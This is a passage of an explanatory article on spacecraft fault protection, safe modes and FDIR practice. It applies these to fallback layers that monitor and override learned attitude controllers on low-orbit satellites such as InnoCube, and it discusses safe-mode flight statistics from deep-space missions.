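# Spacecraft Fault Protection and Safe Modes as a Model for Fallback Layers around Learned Controllers in Low Earth Orbit

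## What do fault protection, safe mode and learned control mean on a satellite?

Fault protection is the set of functions, on board a spacecraft and on the ground, that detect faults and limit their effects. Its best-known response is safe mode, in which the spacecraft suspends its mission, settles into a condition it can survive for days or weeks, and waits for instructions. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used the practice on planetary probes such as Voyager, Galileo and Cassini, and satellites in low Earth orbit use it too. Neural networks now steer some of these satellites, which therefore need a fallback that takes over when a network issues a bad command.

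Spacecraft can differ greatly in what they do to stay safe. In April 2025, NASA's Juno probe went into safe mode twice during one close pass of Jupiter. Each time, it rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna toward Earth (SatNews, 2025). Seen from Jupiter, Earth is never more than about 12 degrees from the Sun, so the same turn also put sunlight on Juno's solar panels. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite in low Earth orbit, instead stops steering. Its neural network turns it by driving small spinning wheels, and *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes separate software that shuts the network off if the satellite rotates faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. InnoCube then tumbles, and the solar panels on its long sides keep it supplied with power.

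### Faults, failures and safe mode

A fault is something wrong inside the system, and a failure is the loss of a function that the system needs. Fault protection acts to keep a fault from becoming a failure. In January 2026, NASA's planet-hunting telescope TESS had a fault when it turned toward a target and its solar panels did not rotate to stay on the Sun. The batteries slowly drained, which would have caused the power supply to fail. According to NASA's *TESS Status Updates* (2026), the satellite detected the low power, entered safe mode on 15 January and returned to operation on 18 January.

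NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a short statement of JPL's practice, defines fault protection as the cooperative design of flight and ground elements to detect and respond to faults. Onboard software handles a fault only if the ground cannot practically respond, or if a response is needed within two weeks of detection. Operators handle the rest. They also diagnose faults and return the spacecraft to normal operation, so the onboard response mostly gives them time to do this. European engineers call the same discipline FDIR, for fault detection, isolation and recovery, and NASA (2012), in a draft handbook, calls it fault management.

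Safe mode is the operating mode that puts a spacecraft in a safe state, which is a physical condition. The distinction is useful because, as InnoCube's shutdown shows, switching off one controller can leave a satellite safe without suspending the rest of its mission.

Stopping can be the wrong response to a fault during an event that has to happen on time, such as entering orbit around a planet. NASA's 1995 practice ranks finishing such an event above the safety of the spacecraft. The European-Japanese probe BepiColombo entered orbit around Mercury on 21 November 2026. When its signal returned after a planned gap, controllers found it in safe mode, and they have since traced the early end of its engine burn to a software glitch (ESA, *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*). The burn delivered about 77 percent of the planned change in velocity (Tangermann, 2026,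 *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks*), which was enough to get the probe into orbit.

A satellite's bus keeps it operating and includes the power system, attitude control, radio and flight computer. The payload does the mission's work, such as taking pictures or running software for customers. Embry-Riddle's *Space Systems Engineering* stresses that engineers have to design the bus and payload together, along with the ground stations and operations team, because the payload determines the pointing, power and heat removal that the bus must provide. Fault protection is a deliberate exception to this dependence. JPL's rule in 1995 was that protection of the bus should not rely on science instruments or their data.

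### The conditions of a safe state

NASA's guidance on starting up flight software quotes several of its centres. Ames Research Center asks for stable temperature and orientation, a positive power balance, a transmitted signal, and a spacecraft that accepts commands but needs none immediately. JPL asks for a sustainable, commandable mode that preserves vital resources and provides at least a bare radio carrier, which can be intermittent if operators can predict when it will be on.

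The power condition means that the solar panels collect at least as much energy as the spacecraft uses, averaged over sunlight and shadow. Safe mode depends on this because, as Morgan notes in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, a complete loss of power shuts down the main computer and the safe-mode software with it. JPL spacecraft therefore have a separate low-voltage response that turns off nonessential equipment before the computer shuts down.

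Temperature is hard to manage because one side of a spacecraft can get very hot in sunlight while the other freezes. According to Morgan, if a deep-space probe's propellant freezes, the probe can no longer manoeuvre, so it drifts out of alignment with Earth and loses contact.

Attitude is the spacecraft's orientation. NASA's *Chapter 11*, part of an online primer on spaceflight, explains that attitude control keeps the antenna pointed at Earth and manages heating and cooling by sunlight. The wrong attitude can therefore break the other conditions one after another. Taken literally, Ames's wording would rule out InnoCube's tumble, because a tumble is not a stable orientation. But the tumble still serves the rule's purpose, since the satellite stays powered. A satellite with panels on only one face might not stay powered while tumbling.

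The spacecraft and its operators must also be able to receive each other's radio signals. Morgan's standard safe mode switches to a low-gain antenna, which has a wide beam and tolerates inaccurate pointing but has a low data rate. When the goals conflict, NASA's 1995 practice puts the safety of the hardware first, then the uplink to the spacecraft, then the downlink. Ranking the uplink above the downlink makes sense because operators can still try sending commands to a spacecraft that cannot transmit, but can only watch one that cannot receive.

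Finally, the spacecraft must be able to stay in safe mode long enough that one missed contact session does not become an emergency. JPL gives 14 days as typical, depending on how often a mission expects contact. The spacecraft must also keep detecting and handling faults in safe mode, because an operator's mistake may have triggered it and a real hardware fault could still follow.

### Low Earth orbit

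Low Earth orbit usually means any altitude below about 2,000 kilometres. InnoCube flies between roughly 508 and 519 kilometres. The time for one orbit follows from Kepler's third law,

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{a^3/\mu},$$

where $a$ is the average distance from the centre of the Earth (about 6,892 kilometres here) and $\mu$ is the strength of Earth's gravity, 398,600 km³/s². That gives just under 95 minutes, or about 15 orbits a day.

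At this height a satellite can spend up to about 36 minutes of each orbit in Earth's shadow. These eclipses put the batteries through many charging cycles a day and shorten how long a satellite can survive with its panels facing the wrong way.

A ground station can contact a satellite directly only during a pass, when the satellite is in view. InnoCube's passes last about 12 minutes at most. A station at middle latitudes also gets no pass on most of the day's orbits, because the Earth turns underneath and the satellite stays below that station's horizon. Some satellites can fill the gaps by relaying messages through other satellites by radio or laser. But a laser link needs precise pointing, which a satellite that has just lost control of its attitude cannot provide.

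The reason for onboard protection in low Earth orbit differs from the reason in deep space. Cassini's signals took well over an hour to reach Earth from Saturn, and Morgan describes a stuck valve that could have burst a tank before the first warning arrived. In low orbit, the radio delay is only a few thousandths of a second, but operators don't always have the satellite in view. JPL did not treat an Earth orbit as a reason for less protection. Morgan lists three safe-mode responses and five low-voltage responses for the Earth satellite CloudSat, compared with one of each for the comet probe Stardust.

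### Learned controllers and their authority

A controller turns measurements into commands. In a conventional attitude controller an engineer writes the rule, for instance a torque proportional to the pointing error plus another that opposes the rotation, and then tunes the two multipliers. A learned controller gets its behaviour wholly or partly from a trained model. Researchers usually train these models by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm runs a great many simulated manoeuvres, scores every step with a reward, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected total

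$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number no greater than one, sets the weight given to later rewards. After training, the controller is a function $u_t = \pi_\theta(s_t)$ that maps the measured state $s_t$ to a command $u_t$.

Such networks are often small. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, report that they usually have two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes, and that a trained network is typically fixed and gives the same output for the same input. The main worry is that nobody can tell from its parameters what it will do in a situation that training did not cover. An engineer can subtract points from the reward whenever the simulated satellite breaks a limit, but the sum above is an average, and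 as Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, the penalty does not guarantee that every run respects the limit. These problems are the reason for a fallback layer, which consists of monitors, limits and backup behaviours that constrain a learned controller or take over from it.

How much a fallback layer has to do depends on what the model can change. Lu and colleagues classify controllers by the commands or mission decisions they control, and Hobbs and colleagues describe a hierarchy of control that runs from the operator's intentions down to the actuators, the devices that move the satellite. Four levels of authority are enough for judging danger.

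| Authority level | Example | Likely cost of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Informs people | A network flags smoke in an image and the satellite sends an alert | A false or missed alert |
| Chooses observations | A scheduler picks the next image to take, or time to recharge, in a simulation that Lu and colleagues review | Lost images, or a drained battery |
| Sets attitude targets | A network on a small satellite picks the direction to face and conventional software makes the turn, in a flight test by Hobbs and colleagues | A sensor facing the Sun, or panels facing away from it |
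| Drives actuators | InnoCube's network commands the torque of its wheels | A fast spin |

The levels differ in speed as much as in severity. An analyst can look at a doubtful smoke alert tomorrow. With conventional software in between, a bad attitude target still leads to an orderly turn, though toward the wrong place. At the actuators there is hardly any time at all: by the figures that Djebko and colleagues give for InnoCube's wheels and mass, full torque about the satellite's easiest axis would take it from rest past 20 degrees per second in under two seconds. The controller runs once a second. (The flight software limits the torque well below that maximum, for this sort of reason.)

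The level at which a network operates does not fully determine how much harm it can do. A scheduler that only picks images seems harmless, but one that also decides when to recharge affects the satellite's power balance. The risk also depends on which actuators the network controls. Hobbs and colleagues regard experiments with attitude as safer than experiments that change a satellite's path. A satellite can turn back from a bad attitude, but it cannot recover spent propellant. In some designs that Lu and colleagues describe, the network only adds a correction to a conventional command. It still drives actuators, but a tight limit on the correction reduces the harm it can do.

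There is little flight experience at any of these levels. Lu and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2026, found 203 papers that apply reinforcement learning to spacecraft, and concluded that the evidence still comes mostly from simulation.

### A model that steers and a model that only runs

The table does not cover AI that runs on compute nodes, which are satellites or payloads whose main work is to run software on powerful processors. Companies have begun to fly data-centre chips for this purpose. A language model that answers a customer's question on such a node may have no authority over the satellite. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a broad review of the field, also puts space-based data centres and the autonomous operation of satellites under separate headings.

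A wrong answer from that model harms the customer but not the satellite. However, the processor draws power and gives off heat, and a safe state depends partly on power and temperature, so a compute node can endanger its bus even when every output is correct. Ordinary safe mode is also a poor fit for a compute node, because it begins by switching off whatever is not essential to survival, and that includes the computing the node exists to do.

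The two kinds of AI could run on the same processor, one serving customers and the other computing steering commands. The steering function would then need protection from the customers' workload as well as from its own errors.

### What carries over, and what low orbit takes away

The conditions that define a safe state look like good candidates to carry over from fault protection to a fallback layer around a learned controller, because they describe the vehicle and do not depend on what kind of software went wrong. JPL's division of labour fits less well. NASA's 1995 practice usually does not require onboard protection against errors in the design of the hardware or software, and it assumes at a minimum that faults occur one at a time. A badly trained network is a design error by any ordinary reading, so a fallback layer has to catch the kind of error that the older practice could leave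 to testing before launch.

The other question is which of the older assumptions fail in low orbit. Trusting a monitor assumes that the radiation that corrupts a model won't also corrupt the monitor. Leaving the diagnosis to operators assumes that they can receive enough data and send enough commands in passes of a few minutes. The instruction to hold a safe state for two weeks assumes that a spacecraft can wait without getting in the way of others. That is reasonable between planets, but at InnoCube's altitude a satellite completes more than 200 orbits in two weeks, on paths that cross those of other satellites.

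## How does a spacecraft detect a fault and put itself in safe mode?

Most fault protection software consists of monitors and responses. A monitor compares a measurement with a preset limit, and a response is a stored list of commands that runs when the measurement stays beyond the limit. *On-Board Model-Based Fault Diagnosis for Autonomous Proximity Operations* (Schulte and Spencer, 2018) explains that engineers normally do the diagnosis when they design the system. They decide which fault a symptom would indicate and tie the symptom directly to that fault's remedy, so the software usually doesn't try to work out what has gone wrong.

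Lunar Flashlight, a shoebox-sized probe that JPL designed to look for ice on the Moon, had a simple system for detecting and responding to faults. In *Fault Management in Small Satellites*, McDonald and Lightsey describe a program that compares the probe's telemetry with a table of limits. When a value is out of limits, the program records the event and passes the fault's number to a second program, which runs the matching response if operators have enabled it. The first program records the event even when the response is disabled, so operators can see how often that response would have run.

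### From a bad reading to safe mode

Suppose a thruster valve on a satellite sticks open. The escaping gas spins the satellite faster and faster, and a gyroscope measures the rate once a second. The first reading above the monitor's threshold triggers no response, because a single high reading may only be electrical noise. The monitor counts consecutive high readings and requests a response when the count reaches a preset number. JPL engineers call this a persistence filter. Morgan writes that the filter also allows for equipment that needs time to start up and can let a different monitor respond first.

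The software starts with the mildest remedy and resends the command to close the valve. If that fails, it might reset the electronics that drive the valve, then shut a second valve upstream and switch to a spare set of thrusters. Under NASA's 1995 practice, responses should follow this order of increasing severity wherever possible. A subsystem deals with its own fault if it can recover without disturbing any other subsystem. If the local remedies fail, or the fault threatens something the satellite needs to survive, the software that protects the whole satellite takes over. It stops the stored command sequence and puts the satellite in safe mode.

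The software needs to locate a fault only as precisely as the remedy requires. If the only remedy for a broken radio is to switch to the other one, the software does not need to find out which part failed. Under JPL's current design principles (JPL, 2025), the software therefore traces a fault only as far as a fault containment region, which is a part of the spacecraft built so that faults inside it cannot spread.

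Many large spacecraft carry two strings of equipment, each a complete chain of units that can do the same job. Switching strings uses up the protection against the next fault. JPL's *Fault Tolerant Design* (1995) recommends tolerating minor failures on the primary string and planning for degraded operation, for example by falling back to a smaller antenna at a lower data rate. The spare may also fail to take over. According to NASA's 1995 practice, JPL had seen this happen many times with systems that engineers presumed redundant.

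### How long should a monitor wait?

A longer persistence count gives fewer false alarms but a slower response. In an invented example of the stuck valve, the leak adds 0.5 degrees per second to the rotation rate every second, so the satellite reaches the threshold of 2 degrees per second after 4 seconds. Trying the close command again and then shutting the upstream valve takes another 2 seconds. Above 5 degrees per second, the satellite's wheels can no longer stop the spin. In healthy operation, one gyroscope reading in a thousand is falsely high, at random.

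The monitor checks 86,400 readings a day. If each reading has a chance $p$ of being false and the persistence count is $n$, the monitor raises about $86{,}400\,p^n$ false alarms a day. When the fault is real, the last reading needed to confirm it arrives at most $n$ seconds after the turn rate crosses the threshold, so the satellite turns at no more than $0.5\,(4 + n + 2)$ degrees per second.

| Persistence count | False alarms | Highest rate reached (degrees per second) |
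|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 a day | 3.5 |
| 2 | One in 12 days | 4.0 |
| 3 | One in 32 years | 4.5 |
| 4 | One in 32,000 years | 5.0 |
| 7 | Practically none | 6.5 |

The false-alarm figures that make a count of three look like the obvious choice assume that bad readings are independent, but real ones often come in bursts. If something disturbs the gyroscope for six seconds once a month, every count up to six gives a false alarm each month, and a count of seven is too slow to save the satellite.

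Adding a second gyroscope can reduce false alarms without adding delay. If the monitor needs both to read high at once, and their errors are independent, the chance of a false reading falls to one in a million. NASA's 1995 practice calls for independent detections like these where a faulty sensor could trigger a severe response, such as an irreversible switch of hardware. However, one gyroscope stuck at a low reading can now keep the monitor from detecting a real spin.

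JPL (2025) requires the response to finish before the harm would occur, which rules out a count of seven here. It also advises engineers to set thresholds where performance becomes unacceptable and to ignore performance that is merely unexpected. It treats false alarms as inevitable, so a response triggered by one must do no serious damage. It also expects thresholds and counts to need adjustment in flight, so operators must be able to change them without a reboot, and the spacecraft should report its "high water marks", the closest that each monitor has come to tripping.

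When a learned controller drives the actuators, a monitor may not have time to take several readings. At full torque, InnoCube's wheels would push it past its rotation limit in under two seconds, and a monitor that needed three readings a second apart would let the fault continue for at least two more seconds. The lower torque limit in the flight software slows the fault enough for a monitor to check its readings before acting.

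### Watchdog timers and restarts

A monitor works only while the computer is running it, so a watchdog timer covers the case where the computer has stopped. The timer counts down continuously, and the flight software resets it after finishing each defined stretch of work. If the software crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the timer reaches zero and forces a restart.

A hardware watchdog is a separate circuit, preferably with its own clock, that can restart a processor that has stopped running any software. A software watchdog is a program that monitors regular signals, or heartbeats, from other programs and restarts any that stop sending them. It can restart one program without disturbing the rest, but it stops if the operating system stops. Designers often use both, so that the hardware watchdog can restart the processor if the software watchdog fails.

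Neither type of watchdog tests whether the software's output is correct. A program that reads a frozen sensor and turns the satellite the wrong way will still reset the timer on schedule. The kind of neural network flown on small satellites performs the same fixed series of multiplications and additions for any input, so it finishes on time even when the input is nonsense. A watchdog can detect that the processor running the network has stopped, but detecting a bad command requires a check on the command or the satellite's motion, such as InnoCube's rate limit.

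A restart clears many faults, including most of those caused by a particle flipping a bit in memory. It does not clear a fault if corrupted data survives the restart, and it does not fix a programming error, which will cause the same fault when the same inputs recur. JPL (2025) therefore calls for each new restart to rely on less saved information, until the computer is running a fully known and tested configuration. NASA's *Initialization*, a page of its software handbook, calls the last stage minimal boot: a stable state in which the spacecraft can take commands and send data while using as few resources as possible. According to JPL, some missions have carried a separate version of the flight software that can run without the file system.

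The software a spacecraft falls back on has to survive whatever damaged the main software. Engineers commonly keep a backup image, a complete copy of software they tested before launch, in memory that the running software cannot change. When the computer starts, a small program calculates a checksum, a number derived from the contents of the main image, and compares it with a stored value. It loads the backup if the two differ or if the main image has failed to start several times. The backup also makes it safer to upload new software, because if an upload is bad, the satellite can load the backup after a few restarts and remain reachable.

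Identical copies can fail together. After the launch of NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt all of its redundant file systems at once. The danger arose during aerobraking, when the orbiter dipped into the Martian atmosphere to shrink its orbit. According to NASA's handbook, the mission could have failed if the computer had then needed the corrupted files to restart or enter safe mode.

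### Low voltage and lost commands

The low-voltage response starts in hardware outside the main computer. Morgan traces what would happen on Cassini if one of its three nuclear generators developed a short circuit:

1. The power subsystem senses that the voltage has stayed below a threshold for a set time. It isolates all three generators and switches off nonessential equipment.
2. It restores the voltage, turns essential equipment back on, including the main computer, and sets three flags to record what happened.
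3. Once the computer is running, its own monitor reads the flags and checks the state of each generator.
4. The computer reconnects the working generators and runs the safe-mode response, which turns off the instruments, lowers the data rates and switches to the low-gain antenna.

The hardware must act before the faulty generator has been identified, so it isolates all of them, while the software has time to be more selective.

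Recovery from low voltage can fail if the equipment that starts first draws too much power. In a ground test, engineers discharged Lunar Flashlight's battery to near the cut-off voltage and ran the safe-mode commands. The radio and the attitude control unit both drew a surge of current as they started, which unintentionally triggered the cut-off, and the power system shut the spacecraft down after eight seconds. In flight, this could have repeated indefinitely, with the battery recovering a little, the computer restarting and the surge shutting everything down again. The team requested a software change to start the radio two minutes after the attitude control unit, so that the solar panels could face the Sun first.

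Loss of the radio link is harder to detect than low voltage, because a broken receiver and a silent ground station look the same from on board. The command-loss timer covers both cases. On JPL spacecraft it usually counts down from several days, and every command from the ground resets it. If it runs out, the software treats the spacecraft as unable to receive and starts changing whatever might be responsible.

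Cassini's command-loss response first puts the spacecraft in safe mode and turns it toward the Sun, then waits 15 hours while operators try to make contact. It then swaps radio units in stages, with pauses of five to seven hours, and finally switches to the other main computer. Fault responses normally shut themselves off after their last step so that a false alarm can't keep them running forever, but Morgan notes that the command-loss response repeats until a command arrives.

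### Why safe-mode software is small

Safe mode has to work before anyone knows what is broken, and any sensor, file or program it relies on may be at fault. NASA's 1995 practice recommends direct measurements over calculated ones for the same reason. A satellite in low Earth orbit can often find the Sun with a few light sensors, and slow its rotation with a magnetometer and electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. It then needs no star camera, satellite navigation or onboard star catalogue. It will point less accurately, but keeping the solar panels in sunlight and communicating over a wide radio beam don't require much accuracy.

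A small program is also easier to test thoroughly, and safe mode needs its own tests because normal operations never exercise it. NASA's handbook attributes the loss of the Lewis satellite to a flawed, unproven safe mode that operators relied on. Lunar Flashlight's safe mode was a fixed list of commands with no branches, which McDonald and Lightsey also count as a drawback because the list cannot adapt to circumstances. Their team's test campaign covered 135 numbered software faults and required 414 command files. It found 20 deviations from the procedure. They class one of these as an issue, the eight-second shutdown, which a test of the commands with a full battery would have missed.

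### When the spacecraft must keep going

Morgan describes how the software handles stored commands differently during a critical event such as orbit insertion, because finishing the event takes priority over safety. If a fault interferes with an ordinary command sequence, the software cancels it and operators must restart it. During a critical event, the software instead pauses the sequence until the fault response finishes, then resumes it.

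The sequence must also survive a computer restart partway through. According to NASA's handbook, a spacecraft with one computer may have to reboot during the event, while a spacecraft with several may ignore the failed computer and continue with the others.

Operators can also switch off selected monitors before the event so that a false alarm cannot interrupt it. NASA's 1995 practice allows this, and Lunar Flashlight depended on it because its software treated every command sequence as non-critical. McDonald and Lightsey judge that a separate rule for critical sequences would have saved the operators significant work, but would have added complexity and made testing harder. JPL (2025) prefers to tie such changes to the spacecraft's mode, so that changing the mode sets all the monitors at once, because an operator with dozens of separate switches might forget to turn one back on.

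### The European levels

European manufacturers usually sort FDIR into numbered levels by what has failed and what responds to the failure. The details vary between companies, but a common scheme runs from 0 to 4.

| Level | What has gone wrong | What responds | Nearest JPL equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An error inside one unit, such as a flipped bit | The unit itself | Routine error correction, which JPL does not count as fault protection |
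| 1 | A unit fails or stops answering | Software that retries, resets or switches to a spare | Subsystem fault protection |
| 2 | The units work, but a function such as pointing performs badly | Software that reconfigures the subsystem | Subsystem or system fault protection |
| 3 | The main computer or its software fails | Separate hardware that restarts or replaces the computer | Watchdogs and computer swaps |
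| 4 | Lower levels have failed, or a vital alarm such as low battery voltage has tripped | Hardware and software that force safe mode | System fault protection and safe mode |

Both traditions share the main principle of handling a fault at the lowest level that can contain it. The European scheme is more explicit about level 2, where most errors of a learned controller would appear, because the sensors, wheels and computer can all pass their own checks while the controller turns the satellite the wrong way.

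The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes the common standards for European space projects. Its 2008 standard on spacecraft operability defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out the mission and two for handling failures. At E1, operators control the mission from the ground, with limited onboard functions for safety. At E2, the spacecraft runs a plan uploaded by operators. At E3, it adapts its operations to events, and at E4 it works toward goals and chooses the steps itself. After a failure, a spacecraft at F1 puts itself in a safe configuration and reports to the ground, and one at F2 also returns to normal operation by itself.

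JPL spacecraft usually enter safe mode and wait for operators to recover them, which corresponds to F1. During an orbit insertion, the same spacecraft has to operate at F2 for a few hours. The E and F levels are separate, so a satellite that pursues goals with a learned planner can still have the simplest fault response. That combination seems sensible for a new and poorly understood controller.

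### Should fault protection be part of the controller?

Engineers have often designed the controller first and added fault protection afterwards. Robert Rasmussen of JPL argued against this in *GN&C Fault Protection Fundamentals*, a February 2008 conference paper (GN&C stands for guidance, navigation and control). A controller estimates the vehicle's state and acts on that estimate. Fault protection does the same, because its monitors estimate state, such as whether a valve is stuck, and its responses act on those estimates. Rasmussen therefore treats fault protection as part of the control problem. In his view, engineers who add it afterwards create a second control system with its own estimate of the same vehicle's state.

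The two systems can then work against each other. In the stuck-valve example, a good attitude controller would fire the opposite thrusters to hold the satellite steady, which would keep the rotation rate below the monitor's threshold while the propellant ran out. A response that turns off a gyroscope could leave the controller steering by the last reading it received. Rasmussen's remedy is to state explicitly what the system is meant to achieve and to give all its parts one shared estimate of the vehicle's state. In the abstract of a 2001 paper, Rasmussen called for fault tolerance as "an intrinsic feature" and for actions "derived by reasoning, not by edict".

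A better controller can also reduce the number of faults. noodley's *GN&C Fault Protection Fundamentals Notes* (2011), a reader's notes on the 2008 paper, distinguishes a variation, which the design already allows for, from a fault, which is a departure from the intended function. A one-second gap in the gyroscope's readings is a fault for a controller that needs a reading every second, but a variation for one that can keep working through the gap.

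One reason to use a separate layer is that a controller and monitor sharing a wrong estimate will both miss the error, while a separate monitor with its own sensor might detect it. Engineers can also test a small separate layer in full and leave it unchanged when they change the controller. A design's flight record matters too. Schulte and Spencer report that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory compared a conventional set of rules with a newer design based on models of the spacecraft's states, using its Solar Probe Plus mission as the test case. Both could express all the protection the mission needed, and the newer design was judged better, partly because reviewers could follow it more easily. The laboratory still kept the rules because they had flown many times.

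Much of the disagreement goes away once the design of fault protection is distinguished from its operation. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) says that engineers have to design normal and off-normal behaviour together. This supports Rasmussen, but it does not require both to run in the same program or on the same processor. The argument for running them separately is stronger for a learned controller than it was in 2008, because a learned controller's response to a fault is so hard to predict. Separate operation is also the idea behind runtime assurance. Rasmussen's warning still applies to the design. The engineers who train the network need to know where the monitor's limits are, and the network's software needs a signal when the fallback layer has overruled it. Otherwise the network may keep issuing commands that work against the correction.

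### What small satellites leave out

Small satellites usually have less of everything described so far. McDonald and Lightsey write that builders of small satellites remove redundant equipment and conservative design choices to save size and money, and that tight launch schedules leave little time to analyse risks. Lunar Flashlight had one flight computer and one general safe-mode sequence. ARMADILLO, a CubeSat that the University of Texas at Austin built to detect tiny debris in low Earth orbit, checked whether each subsystem was responding and power-cycled any that was not. Its main protection was monitoring its battery. At a low charge, it turned off everything except the flight computer and the radio beacon. At a still lower charge, its power system shut the satellite down until the battery had recovered.

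The full rules in JPL (2025) apply to Type I projects, but many are only advice for Type 0 and Type II projects. A Type 0 or Type II project may decide not to protect against every credible single fault, to tolerate false alarms less well, or to do without a minimal boot. In all three classes, the spacecraft must still be able to reach a safe, commandable state without help, and its software must detect and respond to work that does not finish on time, which is usually a watchdog's job.

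McDonald and Lightsey's own minimum is similar. They want a low-power safe mode defined early in the design, a restart voltage high enough to prevent repeated shutdowns, a watchdog that can power-cycle the flight computer, and above all a command-loss timer. They add a "firecode", a radio command that the receiver passes directly to the power system, which cuts and restores power without involving the flight computer.

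The ARMADILLO satellite launched in June 2019, and no one made contact with it until January 2022. At one point its beacon stopped, and the command-loss timer's resets did not restore it because they restarted the software without cutting the power. The firecode cut the power, and the beacon returned.

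## How well have safe modes worked in flight?

A spacecraft that enters safe mode nearly always resumes normal operations, usually within a few days. The best evidence comes from deep-space missions, for which engineers have compiled a record of hundreds of safe mode entries. Losses are rare, but the safe mode itself, or the way operators handled it, contributed to several of them.

### The record in deep space

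In 2018, Travis Imken of JPL and three colleagues assembled a database of 240 safe-mode entries from 21 spacecraft. They drew on records at JPL, NASA's Goddard and Ames centres and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The missions start with Galileo, which left for Jupiter in 1989, and include Cassini, Juno, the Kepler telescope and several Mars probes. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey later used the database in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* to predict how much time a future Mars orbiter would lose to safe modes.

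Some of the 240 entries could not be used in the statistics, partly because some recovery times were missing. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) reports about 180 usable intervals between entries and about 120 usable recovery times. The analysis excludes Galileo's recovery times and covers four of the Mars missions only during their cruise to the planet. It also assumes no cascades, in which a spacecraft re-enters safe mode while its operators are still recovering it.

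The database sorts the causes into hardware, software, operations, environment and unknown. The unknown category exists because operators can recover a spacecraft without learning what went wrong. Among the entries with usable intervals, the mix of causes differed between destinations by more than chance would explain. The mix for these 21 spacecraft would therefore be a poor guide to the causes on a satellite in low Earth orbit.

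Pujari and colleagues fitted both the intervals and the recovery times with a Weibull distribution, which reliability engineers like because two numbers let it take many shapes. The chance that an event has happened by time $t$ is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\theta)^\beta}.$$

The scale $\theta$ is the time by which 63 percent of events have happened. The shape $\beta$ determines whether the event becomes more or less likely over time. The medians in the table follow from the fitted values.

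| | Time between entries | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Usable values | About 180 | About 120 |
| Scale | 228 days | 59 hours |
| Shape | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Mean | 245 days | 56 hours |
| Median | 149 days | 43 hours |
| Share below a given time | 80 percent within 400 days | 71.5 percent within 72 hours |

A shape parameter below one means that safe mode becomes less likely the longer it has been since the last entry. With the fitted values, the chance of an entry is 16 percent in the first 30 days after the previous one, but 11 percent in the 30 days that follow 200 days without one. Pujari interprets this as infant mortality, the tendency of faults to show up early. Pooling 21 different spacecraft could also produce this pattern, even if no individual spacecraft became less prone to safe mode over time. Spacecraft that enter safe mode often supply most of the short intervals, so a long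 interval is partly a sign that the spacecraft rarely enters safe mode.

Recovery becomes slightly more likely with each hour that operators spend on it. A more elaborate fit puts about 5% of recoveries, only about six of the 120, in a separate cluster around nine days. JPL typically requires a spacecraft to survive 14 days in safe mode, which appears to leave ample margin, since under the simple fit fewer than one recovery in a thousand takes longer.

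However, the fit describes only spacecraft that recovered, because the others have no recovery time to record. NASA lost at least two of the 21 spacecraft in circumstances that involved their fallback behaviour, which is still a small number compared with 240 entries. Mars Global Surveyor ran out of power in safe mode in 2006, and Deep Impact probably got stuck repeatedly restarting its computers in 2013.

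### How much mission time do safe modes cost?

A spacecraft that enters safe mode once every 245 days and takes 56 hours to recover loses about 1 percent of its mission time. Operators also need time to discover the entry and, after recovery, to restart normal work. Pujari and colleagues assume a contact every three days, so discovery takes a day and a half on average, and they allow another 12 hours for the restart. These delays raise the average loss to a little under 2 percent.

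Mission planners also need to know how much time an unlucky mission could lose. Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year Mars orbiter mission a million times. The orbiter lost less than 2.8 percent of its time in 95 percent of the runs, and less than 3.7 percent, or 82 days, in 99.7 percent of them.

Some of the choices behind these figures exaggerate the loss. Pujari notes that the recorded recovery times are usually overestimates. The fit also leaves out the time between each mission's last safe mode and the end of its record, which makes safe modes look more frequent than they were. Ignoring cascades, however, understates the loss. Amini, Chien and colleagues (2019) give a higher figure in *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems*. They write that safe modes block about 4 percent of normal operations, and they treat this as a lower bound.

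A loss of 2 to 4 percent matters little if it falls at random during a long survey, but much more when the work has to happen at a particular time. Juno lost all the science from a close pass of Jupiter in October 2016 because it had entered safe mode some hours earlier. Spacecraft with electric engines have a similar problem, because they may have to thrust for months and safe mode turns the engine off. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) applied the JPL fits to a one-year flight from Earth to Venus with the engine always running, and found that two interruptions were more likely than none.

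A count of safe mode entries also combines events of very different severity. *The First Look of Gaia* (2026) describes several levels of safe mode on Gaia, the European star-mapping telescope. Gaia reached the deepest level only twice, in June 2017 and February 2018. Each time, it turned away from its normal angle to the Sun and switched off all non-essential electronics.

### Satellites in Earth orbit

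There seems to be no comparable public collection of safe-mode entries for satellites in Earth orbit. The nearest figures are for whole missions. NASA assessed the lifetimes of 50 missions that its Goddard centre has launched since 2000 and estimated that each spacecraft had a 97 to 98 percent chance of surviving ten years. Small satellites do far worse. Jacklin (2019) found that almost half of small-satellite missions fail wholly or partly. Between 2009 and 2016, 38.2 percent failed even when partial successes were counted as successes.

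The Goddard figure implies that any safe modes those spacecraft entered seldom ended a mission. A satellite that is dead on arrival never uses its safe mode, so Jacklin's figure does not show that safe modes work badly on small satellites. But it does mean that no one should assume a cheap satellite with one computer and little testing will recover as reliably as deep-space spacecraft have.

The deep-space recovery times also need adjusting for low orbit. Operators of low-orbit spacecraft usually wait only hours for the next contact, so they would notice a safe mode sooner, but diagnosis may not be any faster. TESS, which is in a high Earth orbit, took three days to return to operation in January 2026, close to the deep-space average.

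### Protection that shares the fault

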